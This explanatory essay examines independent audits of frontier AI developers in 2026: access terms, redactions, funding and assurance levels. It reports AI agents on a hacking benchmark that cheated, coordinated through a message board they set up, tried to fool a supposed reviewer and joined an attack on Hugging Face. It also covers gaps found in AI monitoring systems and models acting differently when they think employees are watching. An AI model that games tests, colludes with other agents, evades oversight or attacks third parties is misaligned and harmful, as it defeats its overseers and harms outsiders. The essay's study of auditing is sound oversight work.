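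The rules included sensible safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. They could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban them for false reports. But plants chose their own auditors and typically paid them about 24,000 rupees for work that cost up to 40,000 to do properly. Some auditors evidently took few measurements or none.

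The experiment covered 473 plants in two regions over two years. About half stayed in the old system. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges, unannounced, to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
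- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings matched the engineers' (52,500 rupees for the most accurate half and 35,000 for the least accurate quarter).

The researchers also had engineers repeat auditors' readings at some plants under the old system. The auditors had reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particles in smoke, and 73 per cent of their readings fell just below it. The engineers found that 59 per cent of the plants exceeded the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limits. The reforms cut false reports by about 80 per cent.

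These figures give a rough estimate of audit quality in DeAngelo's sense. Under the old system, the engineers found that 44 per cent of readings were over the limit, while the auditors reported about 16 per cent, or roughly a third of the violations. With the reforms, the auditors reported about 86 per cent of violations. Both estimates assume that auditors never reported a violation where there was none. Auditors probably improved at both finding and reporting violations, because they now had the money and a reason to take the measurements and report them honestly.

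Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants in the reformed one, so the improvement didn't come only from more honest firms joining the experiment.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with reformed audits than in the comparison group. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, which fits with the regulator saving its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference in average pollution. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

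Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They expected some reforms to fail alone. Central payment, for example, achieves little if plants can still choose a lenient auditor. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which is weaker evidence that the bonus itself helped.

### What carries over to AI

| | Reformed audits in Gujarat | Frontier AI, late 2026 |
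|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The researchers, by lottery | The developer |
| Who pays? | A central fund | Donors, governments or the developer |
| How can anyone check the auditor's work? | Repeat the measurement | No agreed standard |
| How many auditors are there? | 42 firms in the first year | A handful |
| Who acts on a bad result? | A regulator that can close the plant | Usually the developer |

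The experiment shows that professional rules may achieve little if the audited company still chooses and pays the auditor. METR has mostly avoided the payment problem by relying on donations. But it still depends on developers for access, which may matter more to a research organisation than a fee.

Independent funding, which Koivula and Tlaie argue for, would be the easiest of the reforms to copy. A common fund could pay for auditors' computing time as well as their salaries, so they would no longer need free use of the models they test.

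Random assignment would be harder. The Gujarat plants were legally required to submit an audit, and about 30 per cent still didn't. A developer that volunteers for an audit could call it off if it drew a strict auditor. There are also too few auditors for a meaningful lottery, and a team that spends months learning one company's systems can't switch to another company as easily as an auditor who measures a plant's smoke for a day.

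Repeat checks would work for some AI audits. For example, a second auditor could rerun a test of hacking skill on the same version of the model and compare the scores. But there is no correct answer against which to check a judgement that training didn't teach a model to deceive, so a bonus for accuracy might only reward auditors for agreeing with each other.

The fall in emissions is the least likely result to carry over to AI audits. Plants had a reason to pollute less because the regulator punished serious violations, sometimes by cutting off their electricity. If an AI developer faces no penalty for a bad report, a more honest auditor may inform the public without changing the developer's behavior.

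The Gujarat figures also don't indicate how honest AI auditors are. Many of the pollution auditors made up their readings, but the known problems in AI audits are omissions and cautious wording, and these are known mainly from the auditors' own disclosures.

### Inside the company or at arm's length?

Some critics conclude that auditors with less access but more freedom to report would serve the public better. Chiodo worries that embedded auditors will socialise with a company's staff and find it difficult to criticise people who have become almost friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". Amodei's proposal lets Anthropic redact proprietary information but not findings just because they are unfavourable. Krywko reports that Edwards still expects redactions to be political and commercial decisions.

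An auditor at arm's length has no internal secrets to protect and can publish comparisons between companies, which METR avoided doing in its pilot. It may also see more typical behaviour from the model, because a model might mistake an embedded auditor for an employee. In August 2026 the auditor Transluce reported that frontier models were slightly more cautious when they believed they were talking to employees of AI companies.

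Auditors without deep access aren't necessarily independent, though. In March 2024 more than 200 researchers complained that developers' terms of use left outside testers afraid of losing their accounts or facing legal action, according to ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks*. They asked for a "safe harbor", a promise that developers wouldn't punish responsible testing. A black-box auditor needs much less from the developer than an embedded one, but the developer can still revoke its access.

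Those who favour embedding reply that some questions can't be answered from outside. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that, to find out why agents misbehaved in an incident, investigators need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. The Hugging Face investigation supports this. The researchers noticed gaps in the data OpenAI had given them, and only received a more complete set of transcripts on their third visit. An outsider with the public version of the model would have had no transcripts. For such an incident, an arm's-length auditor may have almost no chance of finding the cause, in which case its freedom to publish makes no difference.

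Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. Bank supervision shows that overseers can work inside a company for years. But METR works inside Anthropic by invitation, while bank inspectors answer to a public authority, and a bank can't remove them for writing a harsh report.

Chiodo wants auditors to have access to a company's people without becoming part of the company. As a compromise, auditors could be based elsewhere and interview staff and use internal systems during fixed visits. Alternatively, an embedded team could rotate its members. Under either arrangement, auditors would lose some of the familiarity that helps them find problems.

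Developers and funders also don't have to choose between the two kinds of auditor. In the constructed example, the embedded auditor alone publicly reports about 24 per cent of serious flaws, and the arm's-length auditor alone reports about 27 per cent. If the embedded auditor finds every flaw that the arm's-length one finds, plus as many again, and both work on the same model but decide separately what to publish, together they report about 40 per cent. The arm's-length auditor reports most of the flaws that anyone could find from outside, and the embedded one adds some that only it could find.

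## What did the deep-access audits of 2026 deliver, and to whom?

In February and March 2026, four developers let METR test their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI inside their companies. METR wrote a private report for each developer and one public report, which included non-public information only if the developers had approved it. That March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*. In the audits that followed, the developer again usually received more than the public did. The audits differed in how much the developer could remove from the public version and in whether the auditor could say that something was missing.

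### Six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in. In perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the programs, the flaw could not be used to break in. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, noticed one another through a shared software store, and set up a message board there. About 1,200 agents used it, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

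Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, whether the test encouraged the behaviour, what happened in what order, how the agents collaborated, how they reasoned, and whether they hid what they did. The three researchers planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days. They questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and used about $400,000 worth of free computing on OpenAI's models.

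The return visits greatly improved the evidence. At first the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. On the third visit it received 1,196, chosen by a simple search for any contact with the message board. The team then drew 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agents that had written them. It concluded that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board. The copy of the board also came from OpenAI, so the check wasn't fully independent, but it greatly reduced the chance that a biased choice of transcripts had misled the team.

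The transcripts provided an explanation for the attack that nobody could have worked out from outside. The agents soon learned how to calculate the flag for any task, but they believed that another AI would read their transcripts and fail anyone who hadn't used the intended flaw. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have just submitted the flags. Instead they spent days trying to fool the supposed reviewer, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked rather than to steal the answers.

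The team could not run the internal research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The agreed scope also left out how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, and what the company planned to repair. METR had asked in July for access to the models and the training data after such incidents. The Decoder reports that, for an even more thorough investigation, METR wanted tests that remove part of the training data to see how the behaviour changes. The public therefore learned a lot from the August investigation about what the agents did, but little about why OpenAI's training had produced agents that would do it.

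The researchers also had far more material than they could read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), so the team gave most of the analysis to AI agents. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages and made errors that the team took some time to notice. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. The team didn't catch the model lying, but wasn't confident that they would have noticed if it had. Having another company's model analyze the transcripts too would have been useful, though OpenAI might not have wanted a competitor's model to process them.

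OpenAI received a private report with more than 100 word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning. It allowed 30 of them in the public version, and the researchers paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some figures and background on how it had trained and used the research model. Even so, the public got an account of the incident that was long, unflattering and not written by OpenAI. Lawmakers could draw on it too, and METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony about the incident on 30 September.

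A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* accused OpenAI of demanding very restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. The criticism is fair about the scope, since a crash investigator who couldn't ask about the cause or the repairs would be of limited use. But OpenAI widened the team's access when the team pointed out gaps, and no law required it to.

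### A test of OpenAI's monitoring

METR and Redwood Research ran another audit at OpenAI that overlapped with the investigation. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each organisation tested the system OpenAI uses to watch its internal agents for misbehaviour. They could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. The researchers worked on company devices that never left the building, and OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

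The researchers found several gaps in the monitoring and described them to OpenAI in a 61-page report. OpenAI says it has patched all the gaps that affected safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood have not verified this. The public had to wait until 22 October for a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the auditors couldn't disclose the redacted material on their own. They said they expected more transparency in future audits.

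OpenAI benefited most, because it learned where its monitoring was weak while it was already expanding the system. The public also benefits if the repairs work, since better monitoring might catch the next group of agents before they attack anyone. Keeping the details private is reasonable, because a description of a gap could help a person or an AI agent exploit it. But a sentence saying whether OpenAI had redacted anything important, like the one at the front of the Hugging Face report, would have revealed nothing to an attacker.

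The auditors could also have told the public more by repeating their attacks after OpenAI patched the gaps. They already knew how the attacks worked, so a second visit would probably have been much shorter. OpenAI and METR have preliminarily agreed on a broader assessment of the monitoring but have not yet settled its scope.

UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* reports that METR and Redwood meant the pilot to try out what deep access to a company's infrastructure could look like, not to make OpenAI's monitoring fully transparent to the public. The auditors gained from this as well, because they went into the autumn's negotiations knowing what such work required.

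### AVERI's narrower bargain

The auditing institute AVERI accepted less access in return for more privacy. Its trial with Google took place in a secure enclave, so AVERI could reuse its questions, and Google could let an outsider test its model with less risk of a leak. The public gained mainly a method, since the model was a minor one.

AVERI is also much smaller than METR. Miles Brundage founded it after seven years at OpenAI, and at its launch in January 2026 it had raised $7.5 million, about a tenth of what METR raised in six months of the same year. Some of the money came from employees of leading AI companies, whose donations METR has ruled out. In The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, Brundage describes these donors as insiders who want more accountability. They may also own shares in the companies that AVERI hopes to audit,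 so their donations could encourage either stricter or more lenient audits.

### The September pledges

Until September, each deep-access audit was a one-off arrangement. Dario Amodei proposed embedded auditors on 12 September, in an essay that called for slower AI development. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent auditors "employee-like access" at the company. Auditors and researchers set out their own conditions in the open letter that month.

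Within weeks, Anthropic named Accenture's Faculty as its first embedded auditor, to test its models and safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*, Faculty's staff would have access "comparable to an employee's". They would observe models during training, speak directly to employees, check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. The two companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. But Anthropic said at the time that the details were still being worked out, and in October it described all its partnerships except METR's as being at an early stage.

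Accenture's main AI business is helping companies and governments use AI. Anthropic presents this as an advantage because Faculty will know how customers use Anthropic's models. This business also earns more when customers trust AI, so Accenture has a commercial interest in good results.

Under an arrangement with Anthropic announced in October, six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models are off limits, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can dispute them in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports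 that Anthropic is encouraging its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks.

Anthropic plans three tiers of access. Auditors in the first tier answer narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. The third tier adds employee-like access, and METR is so far the only auditor in it. SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It has already published a trial review of that chapter in the previous report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review.

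### How fast is Anthropic speeding up?

The autumn's most striking result came from an audit that Anthropic and METR had arranged before the pledges. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. If AI greatly speeds up the development of its successors, dangerous abilities could appear with little warning. Outsiders can't easily measure the speedup, because the most capable models and most of the research stay inside the company.

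METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Anthropic had given it test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, forecasts for future models, and interviews with staff. METR's summary appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. In it, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It thinks AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration, and found no obstacle that would clearly stop further progress over the next 12 months.

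Access to the unreleased models mattered. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks these models rule out a reading that was reasonable from public data alone, that progress had jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos, and had otherwise kept its old pace. He also notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. But Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in a system card about six weeks earlier, so the direction of the finding was not entirely new.

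More access also made METR less sure about the possible obstacles to further progress. Its view changed several times as it received more detailed information, so it has little confidence in its current view. An auditor who had stopped earlier might have published a different view with more confidence.

The public received METR's conclusions but not much of the evidence behind them. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed much of what METR considered most informative, including its analysis of the possible obstacles. METR could disclose that material had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also warned that readers have to rely on its judgement far more than they should for a question of this importance. This is a problem because METR's own researchers disagreed about how to interpret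 the evidence, and outside experts can't help settle the disagreement.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this makes METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that a precise account of what drives the speed-up would be commercially valuable and could also show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risk worse.

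The second reason is good if the details would speed up competitors, and it would apply even to a developer with no interest in profit. But it supports the same redactions as the commercial reason, and outsiders can't tell how much was redacted for each. One solution would be to show the evidence to a few government experts who can keep it secret.

Anthropic probably gained from the report as well. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and some investors may welcome the news that its models are improving twice as fast, though the same news alarms people who worry about losing control of AI. The company promised to publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against its safety policy. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed a threshold in that policy for "dramatic acceleration". If Anthropic agreed and took the precautions the policy requires,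 the audit would have changed a decision as well as informed the public.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own embedded auditors on 16 November. It said the agreements supported its commitments under the White House accord. The auditors have different tasks and terms.

| Auditor | Task | Extent | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months | What employees say needs confirmation before publication |
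| METR | Look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in its first phase | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December | No published results on unreleased models |
| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models to monitor and correct training | Work on training runs alongside OpenAI's researchers | Mainly for OpenAI's own use |

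Apollo Research will examine four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developer, that hard tests don't elicit such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. For the first claim, OpenAI will provide intermediate versions of models, relevant training data, and records of how it intervened in training. Apollo Research had been asking for a similar assessment of training runs, so the pilot may show whether that kind of audit works. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can still withhold material on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

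Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes an unusual rule from Apollo Research's terms. Apollo Research can't publish anything based on conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week during training. Apollo Research could look for the gap in the logs and report it from there. Without access to the logs, it would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI refused, Apollo Research could report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions, but not what the engineer said.

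Auditors can use interviews to decide where to look, but not as evidence by themselves. This rule protects both OpenAI and readers from an employee who is mistaken. It will do a lot of harm if Apollo Research can't see enough records to follow up what it hears, but little otherwise. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo Research can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

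METR will examine one run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and sample intermediate versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a much broader survey of misbehaviour. This run could still be informative because it is OpenAI's largest so far, but finding no misbehaviour in it would be only weak evidence about the others.

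Transluce published the clearest account of its terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Under these terms, its staff will see models' unedited reasoning, a large number of earlier transcripts, and some of OpenAI's internal tests and safety documents. They can ask for more during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers computing, equipment and office space.

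Transluce controls the content of its report, except for redactions and results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The second exception matters because the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed similar behaviour in another internal model, it could not publish the result. The finding would go, unredacted, to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, where Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions. The committee could act on the finding, but customers and regulators would have to trust it to do so.

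Goodfire's work is closest to ordinary consulting. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire will help OpenAI find and correct faults during training. Goodfire will also publish what it learns. The public may benefit from safer models but shouldn't count this agreement as a check on OpenAI's claims.

### Is this employee-level access?

Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, although it will see information that outside auditors have generally not had. METR described a higher standard in October, saying that auditors should ideally have the same access to infrastructure and code, including the code that trains the models, as an employee who studies similar questions.

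Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four auditors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research can talk freely only to employees on an approved list. If any other employee approaches its staff, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This could deter the employees an auditor most needs to hear from, especially after the dismissals at OpenAI that autumn.

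All three dismissed researchers publicly criticised the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. Tomek Korbak called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon quietly. Mikita Balesni recalled watching auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access, and asking colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised the auditors employee-like access. He says nobody had a good answer. All three researchers are in dispute with OpenAI, but their claim about the promise is easy to check against the published terms.

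OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded audits and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the auditors over time. Auditors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list and request a formal statement about something they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving the auditors deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

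A lack of standards doesn't explain why the four agreements fall short of what Altman promised, though it may explain why they differ. Anthropic had no standards to follow either when it gave METR near-employee access in October. The narrowness of the tasks is a better defence for OpenAI. An auditor can judge the quality of tests without reading the staff's messages, just as an employee in one team may never need another team's files. One of the plans for broader access is also fairly specific, since OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027.

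But this defence doesn't cover an audit of whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four auditors will check this, and nobody else has yet agreed to. An auditor would need broad access to do it, because one limited to approved colleagues and documents would struggle to find out which rules people ignore. Mowshowitz still welcomes the agreements as useful work by credible auditors. The public is better off with them, as long as nobody mistakes them for what Altman promised.

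### Who received what

Transluce's six weeks begin in early December and Apollo Research's assessment takes four months, so their full results will not be public until 2027. In the table, "promised" marks anything announced but not yet delivered.

| Audit | What the auditor got | What the developer got | What the public got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation (OpenAI) | About 1,300 transcripts and talks with nine researchers, but no use of the main model | A private report with over 100 excerpts of raw reasoning | A detailed account with 30 raw excerpts and a statement about redactions |
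| Monitoring pilot (OpenAI) | Three weeks with internal code, documents and some staff | A 61-page report on gaps, which it says it has patched | A broad summary, with no independent disclosure of redactions and no check on the repairs |
| AVERI's trial (Google) | A private test, without access to the weights | An outside test that didn't expose its model | A method that others can use |
| Study of AI acceleration (Anthropic) | 11 weeks of internal data and interviews | An independent estimate, and control over the evidence | METR's conclusions, without much of the evidence |
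| METR's embedded team (Anthropic) | Near-employee access for six people, and no veto over its reports | Promised: an outside view of its risks and practices | Promised: METR's own assessments, with redactions it can dispute |
| Faculty (Anthropic) | Promised: access comparable to an employee's | Promised: tests of its models and safeguards | Promised: reports of incidents and a fuller account of the risks |
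| Apollo Research (OpenAI) | Promised: selected models, records and approved staff | Promised: a test of four safety claims | Promised: two reports |
| METR's new assessment (OpenAI) | Promised: models, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Promised: a search for misbehaviour that it may have missed | Promised: public reporting on the results |
| Transluce (OpenAI) | Promised: six weeks with selected models and internal tests | Promised: a review of its tests, with the full findings going to a board committee | Promised: a report on released models only |
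| Goodfire (OpenAI) | Promised: deep access to internal models | Promised: help with monitoring and correcting training | Promised: general lessons from the work |

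## What should an access agreement contain, and what does the law require?

How much the public learned from the audits of 2026 depended largely on terms that the developer and the auditor agreed on before the work began. Outsiders rarely see these terms, because developers usually grant non-public access through one-off contracts, as Brundage and colleagues point out. An agreement has to cover the whole process, from the question the auditor will answer to how any problems it finds will be fixed. One bad term can undermine the rest. For example, full access to the weights does little for the public if the developer can veto the report.

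### The question and the strength of the answer

Developers have promised outsiders access to their operations, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to make the results useful. Access lets an auditor look, but the auditor has evidence only when it observes something that would probably have been different if the developer's claim were false. Suppose the claim is that a monitor watches every AI agent the developer runs internally. The auditor could read the monitor's code, but the code might be the same even if staff had exempted half of the agents. Comparing a list of all the agents with the monitor's records would give much better evidence, and the records may be less sensitive than the code. The parties should therefore write down the claim and work out what would count against it before they discuss access.

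A narrow audit question favours the developer, which can keep awkward subjects out and prepare for the rest. It can also suit an auditor with only a few weeks, who may be able to give a firm answer. A broad question usually serves the audience better, because they also care about flaws that nobody thought to list, but the answer may be vague. A reasonable compromise is a specific question plus the right to follow up any serious finding. That right would have been useful to the Hugging Face investigators, whose agreed scope left out how training had produced the agents' behaviour.

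The parties should also agree on how strong a conclusion the audit can support. Brundage and colleagues designed their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. The sample conclusions in the table are illustrations, not their wording.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | Strongest conclusion | Recommended for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely what the developer provides | "This version passed our tests, if the developer described it correctly" | Frontier AI generally, now |
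| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | "In the systems and records we examined, the company managed these risks as it claimed" | The most advanced developers, soon |
| AAL-3 | Few assumptions, and a review of all the relevant systems and processes | "The company as a whole manages these risks as it claims" | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out serious deception by the company | "The company did not deceive us about anything important" | Not yet feasible |

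A developer gains when readers take an AAL-1 audit for something stronger. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which someone treats the result for one component as a verdict on the whole company. For example, a model may pass every test while the company stores its weights carelessly. Readers are less likely to make this mistake if the audit report has to state its assurance level next to its conclusion.

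### Who picks the auditor, and who pays

The developer benefits most when it chooses the auditor, pays it and can choose a different one next year. Banning payments that depend on the result helps only a little. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year and expects to keep the client for another four years unless it publishes something harsh. Publishing harsh findings could then lose it up to $4 million, although no payment formally depends on what it finds. Much of this pressure goes away if the auditor is appointed for several years and the developer can end the appointment only for reasons listed in advance. This favours the auditor and the audience, but the developer may get stuck with a careless auditor, so the listed reasons should include bad work.

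Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement so that a developer can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties, and they want a waiting period for people who move between auditing and industry. Having someone other than the developer assign the auditor, as in the Gujarat experiment, would probably favour the audience most, but a developer that volunteers for an audit has little reason to accept this.

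Letting the developer choose from a list of accredited auditors is a partial solution, and much depends on who keeps the list. Brundage and colleagues propose a body like the one that oversees the accountants of US public companies, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, similarly asks who will audit the auditors under the White House accord. Her company sells accredited AI assurance, so it would probably gain from a rule limiting audits to accredited firms.

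### Access, and proof that it is the right model

An agreement that grants "white-box access" is open to dispute, because researchers disagree on whether the term includes fine-tuning. A vague term favours the developer, which controls the systems and so gets to interpret it. The auditor is better off with a list of what it may do, such as fine-tune the model on its own data, edit the model's written reasoning or read activations from any layer. A list can also help the developer, which can attach conditions to the riskiest items instead of refusing the whole category. For instance, the developer might require that fine-tuned copies never leave its servers.

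The auditor also needs proof that it is testing the model that customers use. One easy method is to compute a cryptographic fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters even one weight in the file. The auditor watches the developer compute fingerprints for the test model and the deployed one, and checks that they match. Developers often compress a model before deploying it, which changes the fingerprint, so the auditor should test the compressed version. Filters, standing instructions and settings need a similar check. Requiring these checks in the agreement benefits honest developers and the audit's audience.

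Charnock and colleagues add that the tested version should remain available after the developer replaces it, so that others can repeat the tests. Keeping an old model running costs the developer money, but it means that others could check whether the developer published only its best runs.

### Data, computing power and time

AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations that Charnock and colleagues discuss, requires "sufficient technical access" to assess the audit's subject. In a contract, wording like this favours whoever decides what is sufficient, normally the developer. The auditor can protect itself by calculating how much access the audit question requires.

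Suppose an auditor is looking for misbehaviour that occurs in one transcript in 1,000. If the auditor reads 300 transcripts, the chance of seeing at least one case is 26 per cent. With 3,000 transcripts, it is 95 per cent (1 minus 0.999 to the power of 3,000). An agreement that guarantees 3,000 transcripts therefore gives the auditor a good chance of finding the problem, but only if the auditor draws them at random, because a selection made by the developer may contain no cases.

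The period of access should start when the auditor's access works, not when the parties sign. In an audit of 20 business days, a week of broken logins uses up a quarter of the auditor's time. If the deadline stays fixed, delays favour the developer, even unintentional ones. If the auditor gets the lost days back and the developer has agreed not to release the model before the audit ends, the developer has a reason to fix the logins quickly.

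### Staff and methods

Companies that undergo assessments in other industries often appoint a liaison, an employee who coordinates the work. Charnock and colleagues suggest that AI developers do the same, to save everyone else time. The arrangement favours the developer if the auditor can speak only to people the liaison has approved. The auditor learns more if it can contact anyone who worked on the subject of the audit and talk to them privately.

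Employees also need to know what they may say, especially after the dismissals at OpenAI. The agreement could list the topics that staff may discuss with the auditor and protect anyone who keeps to them. The auditor would hear more, staff would risk less, and the developer would have a clear rule to enforce against real leaks.

If the developer has to approve the auditor's methods, it can prepare for the tests and block those it expects to fail. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures and criteria instead of validating the ones a company has picked. The developer still needs protection from experiments that could disrupt a product or release something dangerous, so the agreement could let it veto tests on those grounds only and require it to give reasons that the auditor may publish. Bucknall and colleagues would also let the auditor keep its test questions from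 the developer.

### Who hears first, and what gets published

Developers usually want to see the findings before anyone else. This can benefit the public, because the developer can correct mistakes in the report and fix dangerous flaws before attackers read about them. But correcting facts can turn into negotiating conclusions. Brundage and colleagues favour a structured opportunity to correct factual errors. An agreement could provide this by requiring the developer to make all its comments in writing and the auditor to publish any that changed a conclusion. It could also require that the board receive the full report at the same time as the managers whose work it criticises, so that the managers can't soften it first.

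The most important terms in an access agreement are those that control publication. A developer with the right to approve the report can suppress it. A right to redact only on listed grounds, such as security and trade secrets, is much narrower, but a developer might still stretch those grounds to hide a bad result. Readers can guard against this only if they know that something has been removed.

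The hospital example can also show why an auditor's right to disclose redactions matters. Out of 100 models, 20 have a serious flaw, and an auditor with deep access finds 18 of them. The developers redact all 18 findings. They also redact real trade secrets from a tenth of the other 82 reports. If the auditor can't mention redactions, every report looks clean, and the hospital learns nothing from them. If the auditor can mention them, the 100 reports divide as follows.

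| Report | Number of models | Chance that a model in this group is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor discloses a major redaction | 26 | 69% |
| No major redaction | 74 | 2% |

The hospital, which buys only if the chance of a flaw is below 10 per cent, can now choose safely from the 74. But about eight safe models lose the sale because their developers had real secrets to protect. If the auditor can also state whether the redactions affect its conclusions, those developers can protect their secrets without losing the sale. This stronger right therefore helps honest developers as well as the audience.

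The agreement should set a date after which the auditor may publish even if the developer hasn't replied. Without one, the developer can suppress a report just by taking a long time to review it.

### Disputes and repairs

If the developer settles disputes about its own redactions, it will usually win. A committee of its board is a better judge, especially if the members are independent of management, but they still have a duty to the company. An outside expert allowed to read the unredacted report would favour the report's audience most, but with some extra risk of a leak.

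The rules for publishing during a dispute also matter. The developer gains from every objection if the whole report has to wait, but gains much less by stalling if the auditor can publish the rest on time and mark the disputed passage.

Many audits end when the auditor delivers its findings. The developer can then announce that it has fixed everything, as OpenAI did after the test of its monitoring, and nobody outside the company can check. The parties can avoid this by reserving a few days for a second visit in the original agreement. The auditor should repeat the tests that failed and add new variants, because the developer may have fixed only the examples in the report. A developer that made good repairs also benefits, since people are more likely to believe the auditor's confirmation than the developer's own claim.

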